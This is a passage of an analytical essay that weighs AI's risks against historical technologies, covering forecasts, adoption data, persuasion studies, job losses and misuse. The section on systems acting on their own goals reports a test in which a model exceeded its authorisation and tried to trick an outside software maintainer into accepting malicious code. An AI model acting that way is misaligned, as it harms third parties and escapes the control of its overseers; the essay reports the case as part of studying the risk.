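The estimates in the other two rows also depend heavily on how cases are chosen and classified. The five upheavals are on the list partly because people remember them as upheavals, which makes harm look more common than it was. The longer list counts much the same technology three times, as electricity, refrigerators and washing machines. Merging them into one case raises the estimate from 38% to 45%. If the extra deaths in British towns such as Manchester in the 1830s would have happened without factories, the AI forecast based on the five upheavals falls from 71% to 57%.

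Even if everyone agreed on the five cases and how to score them, a result of four out of five would be compatible with a wide range of true rates. Someone who started with no opinion about the rate could be 90% sure only that it was between about 42% and 94%.

Adjusting for what is new about AI doesn't remove the disagreement either, because forecasters can apply the same adjustment to different starting estimates. Suppose three forecasters each start with a different corrected estimate and agree that modern institutions halve the odds of harm. The first forecaster's odds fall from 5:2 to 5:4 (56%), the second's from 5:8 to 5:16 (24%), and the third's from 13:1 to 13:2 (87%).

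Manheim makes the same criticism of his own method. He asks whether AI should be compared to technological revolutions or to the emergence of a smarter species, and says that with so few cases, people's views about what is different now could easily outweigh the base rate.

### Whether AI belongs with tools at all

Some of Cowen's critics think no class of past inventions is a fair guide to AI. They argue that presses, looms and railways magnified what people were already trying to do, whereas an AI system that can set its own intermediate goals and pursue them without supervision may do things that nobody intended. On this view, the safety record of past tools is not evidence about how safe such a system would be.

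This is a serious objection, because the people who operated past technologies also limited the harm. Slave traders were brutal, but they had a financial interest in keeping captives alive. It mattered that Vasily Arkhipov in 1962 and Stanislav Petrov in 1983 could stop and judge whether an attack was real. An AI system that acts alone might have none of the interests that restrained people, and there might be nobody in a position to check its decisions before it acts.

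Some things in history have spread or acted without a single person in control. Once smallpox had reached the Americas, it spread without an operator and nobody could have recalled it, but it could not plan. Armies and trading companies do plan, and they can be very hard for any individual to stop, but they consist of people who sometimes refuse orders. A capable AI system could copy itself as a disease does and also pursue a goal as an organisation does, a combination found in none of the five cases.

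If AI fits no earlier category, neither the safe record of past inventions nor the fate of the Neanderthals shows how dangerous it is, and the evidence has to come from studying AI systems. But for much of what people do with AI, it is still a tool. When a government uses it for propaganda or an employer uses it to replace typists, a person chooses the aim, so radio and the telephone exchange remain useful comparisons.

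### Catastrophes that leave no record

The claim that no invention has ever killed everyone has another problem, because if one had, nobody would be alive to report it. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be seen.

Imagine 1,000 planets whose inhabitants each develop ten dangerous technologies, and suppose that every one of those technologies has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The share of planets that survive all ten is:

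**0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60**

On about 600 planets, historians can truthfully write that no technology has ever destroyed their species. If the same technologies were perfectly safe on another 1,000 planets, historians there would write the same sentence, so neither group can tell from it which kind of planet they live on.

Philosophers disagree about whether a historian's own survival is evidence that their planet is safe. Of the 1,600 surviving planets in the two groups, 1,000 are safe, so a historian might conclude that the chance of living on a safe planet is 62.5% instead of 50%. Others reply that a historian could never have observed anything except survival, and so learns nothing from it. On either view, the clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

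The record of 100 harmless inventions would be weak evidence even without this bias. If each invention had a 3% chance of causing extinction, there would be about a 5% chance of surviving all 100. Most of them, such as bicycles and power looms, could not have killed everyone. If only nuclear weapons could have, the reference class has one member. The rule of succession then gives a 33% chance of extinction from the next such technology, but that figure comes almost entirely from the two imaginary cases the rule adds.

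Survivorship bias matters much less for disasters that leave many people alive. Records of the Black Death and the Second World War exist because most people survived them. But a milder form of the bias affects regional catastrophes, because the worse a disaster is for a society, the more likely outsiders are to write its history. The Taíno of Hispaniola left no written count of their own people, so estimates of how many died depend on Spanish reports and DNA from graves.

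Near misses stay in the historical record even when the full disaster would have left no one to record it. The false alarm of 1983, for example, shows that nuclear war was possible, which a list of past wars does not. Forecasters can therefore learn something about extreme risks by studying failures that people caught in time, though they must use judgement to decide how close each one came to disaster.

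### How forecasters use the comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). It asks them to place AI on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their broad impact on society. Credit cards, for example, are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives respondents' average forecasts for AI's impact by 2040, from a survey in April and May 2026.

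| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10: technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts thus gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity, and a 35% chance that it would reach one of the top two levels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first survey, in the summer of 2025, experts gave a 32% chance of reaching the top two levels and the public gave 22%.

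The groups taking part were not identical, so the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times give a better measure of change. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The share of these experts who chose level 8 as the most likely result rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice in 2025 had been level 7.

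The institute misreported a different question from the 2025 survey. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote does not necessarily have a 55% chance of winning the election.

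The two can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, 80% of the panel will choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, 17% will choose it anyway. The expected share is:

**0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 17% ≈ 23%**

An expert who answered 23% could therefore have believed the chance was only 10%. The institute corrected the wording by early December 2025. The error did not affect the forecasts on Silver's scale.

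Those forecasts are also easy to misuse because the scale measures the size of a technology's impact, not whether it is harmful. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that started a world war could both reach level 9. Murphy and colleagues give the printing press and the Industrial Revolution as examples of that level. Electricity, one level lower, did less harm than either, but these three cases don't show that a higher level means more deaths, since agriculture's harm came slowly and a vaccine could score highly by saving lives.

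When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Experts also expected a larger impact than the public did. But a positive overall effect could still include the bad period Manheim describes, or many deaths outweighed by larger gains elsewhere. Most experts (68.4%) also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

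*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is more directly about safety, asked 272 experts in 37 countries how severe different harms from AI would be. One scenario assumed that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Asking about severity avoids the ambiguity of Silver's scale, though the answers still depend on judgement.

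Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, the choice of participants and anchoring on suggested numbers among the weaknesses of expert surveys. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. Asking the same people the same question repeatedly, as the institute does with its panel, makes changes over time easier to trust but doesn't show which wording produces more accurate estimates.

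Forecasts of what AI can do by a set date are easier to check. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. By early May, before the survey closed, testers had measured a model at 3.1 hours, which was most of the increase experts expected by December.

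## How fast AI is spreading and which harms have appeared

Steam engines and electric motors took decades to change how most people worked, which gave workers, engineers and governments some time to adjust. The most common reason people give for rejecting the historical comparison is that AI will not allow that much time.

### The case for decades

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the best-known argument for a slow transition. They separate four steps: inventing a method, building it into a product, learning to use the product, and changing organisations and laws to suit it. An AI company can deliver a new product to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but the last step requires people to agree with one another. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although keeping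 it is very costly.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish deployment, which makes a technology available, from diffusion, which they measure by how much people use it and for what. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of their original essay, quotes their forecast that the largest effects will come "on the timescale of decades". They expect this even if AI keeps improving quickly, so an impressive new model does not refute the forecast, and figures on use are a better test of it.

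The writer Jason Crawford reached a similar conclusion in 2024 on his blog, Roots of Progress. He guesses that the transition to AI will take decades, though he notes that each great transition was faster than the last. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Factories took more than 50 years to adopt steam engines widely, ships and locomotives took about a century, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. Engines first had to become lighter, more efficient and able to turn a wheel smoothly. Electric motors were also slow to change factories.

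Part of his evidence is out of date. In 2024 he wrote that AI had little memory and could hardly plan, but by May 2026 a model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours. His point about redesigning whole systems around a new machine doesn't depend on those weaknesses.

### The case for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument starts with research. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that running a model of a given quality becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times:

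**10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many AI researchers each year**

Suppose AI systems one day do as much research as all human scientists. If the trend then continued for a year, total research would rise from 2 units (1 human and 1 AI) to about 26, a 13-fold increase.

To show what this might feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the history of 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The United States drops the first atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the project to build one. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. People do not think or negotiate any faster, so it is as if everyone were awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

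The same arithmetic applies to how long past societies took to adjust to new technology. New York took nine years to start clearing away its dangerous overhead wires. If technology had been changing ten times as fast, the city would have been dealing with 90 years of inventions in that time, from the first electric street lamps to the technology of 1970.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from more research effort to more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be slower in fields that need expensive or slow experiments, such as drug development. Growth of 25 times a year also requires people to make more chips and generate more electricity. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't really rebut the argument, because they discuss how fast people adopt inventions, while MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss how fast inventions appear. Both could be right, in which case inventions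 would arrive much faster than laws and habits could respond.

Slow adoption also protects people from some harms better than others. Weavers' jobs are safer if mills take 50 years to buy power looms, but slow adoption of a weapon does little to protect a city, because a single group that has the weapon could attack it.

### What the adoption figures show

Surveys of AI use in the United States produce very different results depending on what they count. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* covers anyone who uses generative AI (which produces text, images or code) at work or at home. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports a survey that also asks about hours. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, and Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the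 Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, give Gallup's figures on how often employees use AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, cites the Census Bureau's survey of businesses.

| Measure, United States, 2026 | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who use generative AI at work or at home | 62% | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 45.2% | Nordqvist |
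| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| Workplaces that use AI | 25.0% | Lichtenberg |
| Employees who use AI daily | 16% | Kemp |
| Working hours spent using generative AI | 6.3% | Nordqvist |
| Working hours saved | 2.2% | Nordqvist |

AI has reached most people but takes up little of their working time. The average worker, counting those who never use generative AI, spends about two and a half hours of a 40-hour week using it and saves about 53 minutes as a result.

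This is still fast by historical standards. Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1900, 18 years after the first public power stations opened. Generative AI reached 6.3% of working hours three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, about five times as fast. The two shares don't measure quite the same thing, and the first few percent may be the easiest to reach. Many businesses may still be at the stage of the factory owners who bought an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study based on Census Bureau data, found that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. Of those, 57% used it in three or fewer parts of the business, such as sales.

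Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise finds that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count people who try a product, and that getting online in the 1990s first meant buying an expensive computer. That is a fair criticism of the user counts, but the growth in working hours spent using AI is harder to dismiss. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited an earlier estimate that generative AI took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The 2026 share is almost double the top of that range. The share of businesses using AI is also 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

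The effect on output is much smaller. If workers used all the time they saved just as productively, output per hour would rise by a little over 2%, roughly a year's normal growth. That figure is also based on workers' own estimates. Stanford HAI finds measurable gains in narrow tasks. According to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), output per worker is rising quickly in a few American industries that use AI heavily, while their payrolls shrink.

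These figures suggest that AI is spreading several times faster than electricity did, but they don't yet show a century's worth of change happening in a decade. That doesn't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, because they expect such acceleration only once AI can do the work of human researchers.

### Persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use

Narayanan and Kapoor note that few observers foresaw one of the first harms from chatbots, "AI psychosis". This is a popular name for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a flattering chatbot. They say the election manipulation that many people had predicted had not materialised by September 2025. Doctors and journalists have reported cases of AI psychosis, but these reports don't show how common it is. Researchers have studied political persuasion much more thoroughly than AI psychosis.

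In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included four world debating champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

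| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and message length, it made only about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell them apart.

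In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But giving a few pence to a respected charity is a mild test of that prediction.

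When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders, and no effect on a new decision to donate.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether AI can change people's political views when they haven't agreed to a political argument. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

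The secret campaign moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, though a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people in the secret group never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention persuades much less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

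Velez and colleagues chose a topic on which few people have firm views, so a secret campaign on abortion or immigration would probably have even less effect. But they kept the instructions restrained and did not train the model specifically to persuade. A company or government that cared less about detection might have a larger effect. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and people noticed quickly.

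Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's persuasive advantage in experiments has carried over to real politics, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks it may be hard to turn this ability into real influence. The lack of evidence is reassuring about large effects but much less so about small ones, because a covert campaign that moved 1% of voters could decide a close election without anyone being able to tell.

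Studies have measured AI's ability to persuade and found that its effect in ordinary use is small, but the claim that it harms a whole society rests only on argument. The German radio studies suggest that control of the medium matters more than eloquence, because broadcasts helped the Nazis only after they had taken over the stations. People can now switch to another chatbot or read something else, so the danger would be greater in a country where one government controlled every widely used system.

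AI can also spread false accusations, as the witchcraft manuals did. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI could raise their belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one leading model almost always refused to argue for one. The printers of the *Malleus* had no comparable way to make the book safer, but anyone who runs a model without such safeguards can leave the instruction out.

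### Jobs

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers usually lay off each month. The count leaves out companies that stopped hiring, and it may include some that used AI as an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway. Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries.

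The monthly figures also vary widely. A firm that tracks layoffs found that employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of the month's total, but only 1,265 in October. Building data centres for AI had raised construction employment about 319,000 jobs above its usual trend since 2022. Many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished, and people laid off from work such as graphic design are unlikely to get them.

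Other evidence shows very little effect on jobs so far. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that two-thirds of firms using AI mainly used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% said they had cut jobs because of it.

The clearest signs of harm are among particular groups of workers. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below the expected level in August 2026. But companies had other reasons to hire fewer young programmers after the boom of 2021. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people who lose AI-exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over suffer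 most.

Older telephone operators had the same difficulty when dial telephones arrived, but young women entering the labour market at the time found other jobs. If the Stanford estimate is right, beginners are doing worse now. The gains are uneven too. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports, using Gallup data, that people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already.

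Small losses today are weak evidence about the next 20 years. Crawford points out that railways at first increased the number of horses in America, because people and goods still had to get to and from the station. Horses lost most of their work only later, when engines could make those trips too.

Goldman expects AI eventually to displace about one worker in 11, or about 15 million Americans (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). At 11,000 jobs a month, that would take more than a century, so the forecast depends on job losses becoming much faster. Goldman's economists think this may happen in a recession, because companies have usually waited for downturns to lay off workers replaced by automation. The history of telephone operators supports this view, since young women's employment fell after the switch to dial in the cities hit hardest by the Depression.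 American employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, so a recession that would test this view may be near.

Researchers have measured some loss of livelihood but have only forecast large-scale loss. None of these figures measures hunger or violence, which made losing work dangerous in England in 1830.

### Misuse, weapons and rivalry

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists several kinds of misuse reported in the past year. People linked to governments have used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, extremist groups have used it to recruit, and propagandists have used it to write quickly in many languages. The institute adds that these examples do not show how effective such methods are.

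AI also helps hackers. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about 30 governments, said in February 2026 that criminals and state-linked hackers were using AI, but that nobody yet knew whether it would help attackers or defenders more. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

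According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner make a biological weapon. This is a judgement about possible harm, not evidence that any has occurred. Both documents are also dated, as models have since become much more capable.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares this danger to that of nuclear technology. The knowledge that helps to design a drug may also help to design a disease, much as synthetic ammonia served both farms and shell factories in 1914. A nuclear bomb needs rare materials and large facilities, but people can copy an AI model cheaply once its files are public. The comparison leaves out the laboratory, materials and practical skill that a biological weapon also requires, so better instructions remove only one of several obstacles.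 How much danger AI adds depends on whether a lack of knowledge was what stopped people before.

Researchers and companies have documented individual cases of AI misuse, but nobody has a reliable total for the harm. The risk of mass killing with the help of AI is supported only by argument, not by documented cases. It still deserves attention because harms of this kind are heavy-tailed, so we can learn little about the largest incidents from a record of small ones.

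The expectation of powerful AI could also do harm before the technology arrives. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people act on what they believe is coming, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. As a precedent, Russia's planned railways alarmed German generals years before the first train could run. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might reason the same way. Jedlička's argument is theoretical and offers no measurements, but it does not depend on any forecast of AI's capabilities.

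### Systems that act on goals of their own

Unlike the historical technologies, AI can choose a method that its user had not thought of. The AI Security Institute describes a test in the summer of 2026 in which a model went beyond what the institute had authorised while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had set the challenge, but the model chose to try to trick an outsider, who maintained a piece of publicly available software, into accepting malicious code.

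The institute has documented AI systems taking harmful steps nobody asked for. This doesn't show that a system has lasting aims of its own or would resist being switched off. Arguments about a general loss of human control are still about future systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can keep AI under control without first making sure that it has the right goals. They think this needs no scientific breakthrough and doesn't seem particularly hard. A bank limits what cashiers can do and checks the accounts, so it doesn't have to rely on every cashier's honesty. They argue that AI similarly depends on permissions, money and equipment that people can withhold, and that a system could not overcome these limits just by improving its own design.

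The reply is convincing for an AI that works inside one organisation with good records. It is weaker when a system can contact strangers, such as the software maintainer in the institute's test, who was outside the organisation running it. Persuasion can also get round limits that people enforce, and AI has become better at it than experts in writing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

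Faults can also reach people faster than they used to. Electricity spread slowly, but a company can now release a new AI model to hundreds of millions of people at once. As long as the company controls the copies, it can quickly withdraw or correct the model, which nobody could do with smallpox or a printed pamphlet.

### Indicators for a forecaster

Makrehchi proposes five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies: (1) whether its progress remains predictable, (2) whether it improves itself without human oversight, (3) whether audits and incident reports reduce harm, (4) whether computing power and energy still limit it, and (5) whether schools, laws and labour markets adapt within years. The third and fifth are the easiest to compare with history.

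He is optimistic because societies have eventually absorbed every earlier shock, including the European arrival in the Americas. This holds for the world as a whole, but not for the Taíno of Hispaniola. An indicator therefore needs to show who is being harmed as well as whether the average person is coping.

Electric motors, a useful comparison for the speed of AI adoption, took about 20 years to go from 5% of American factory machinery to half. If generative AI followed the same S-shaped curve from its level in May 2026, it would be used for about 11% of working hours in 2030 and half around 2045. The thresholds in the table are rough judgements.

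| Indicator | Historical case | Counts towards a costly transition | Counts against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working hours spent using AI | Electric motors in factories | More than 20% by 2030, with little change in laws or training | About 11% or less by 2030 |
| Pay compared with output per worker | Britain, 1800–1830 | Output rises for five years or more while typical pay does not | Pay rises along with output |
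| Employment of displaced workers and beginners | Handloom weavers; telephone operators | Both groups do worse each year, even without a recession | Beginners find other work within a few years |
| Control of widely used chatbots | German radio, 1933 | One government or company can impose a political line, and users have no alternative | Independent audits expose bias and users switch |
| Time from a documented harm to an enforced rule | New York's wires; power station smoke | Decades, or nobody measures the harm | One to nine years |
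| Unauthorised actions by AI agents | The nuclear false alarm of 1983 | Victims discover them, and they become more serious | Testers catch nearly all of them first |
| Governments' fear of a rival's lead | Russia's planned railways, 1913 | Leaders say they must act before a rival is ready | Rivals agree on limits and ways to check them |

A single bad reading would mean little. Fast adoption, for example, is dangerous mainly if rules and training fall behind, and it also brings benefits sooner. The expert panel's forecasts concern the size of AI's impact, so they could be checked against the first row but would be much less relevant to the other rows.

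The indicators also differ in how much they matter for safety. The first three would give early warning of hardship like that of the handloom weavers, which ruined many lives but killed far fewer people than war and conquest did. The last four concern political control, slow regulation, accidents and war. They are harder to quantify, and a good reading can turn bad within weeks. In 1913, the great powers of western and central Europe had been at peace with one another for four decades. German generals' fear of Russia's new railways was one of the few indicators that would have pointed to the war that began the next year.
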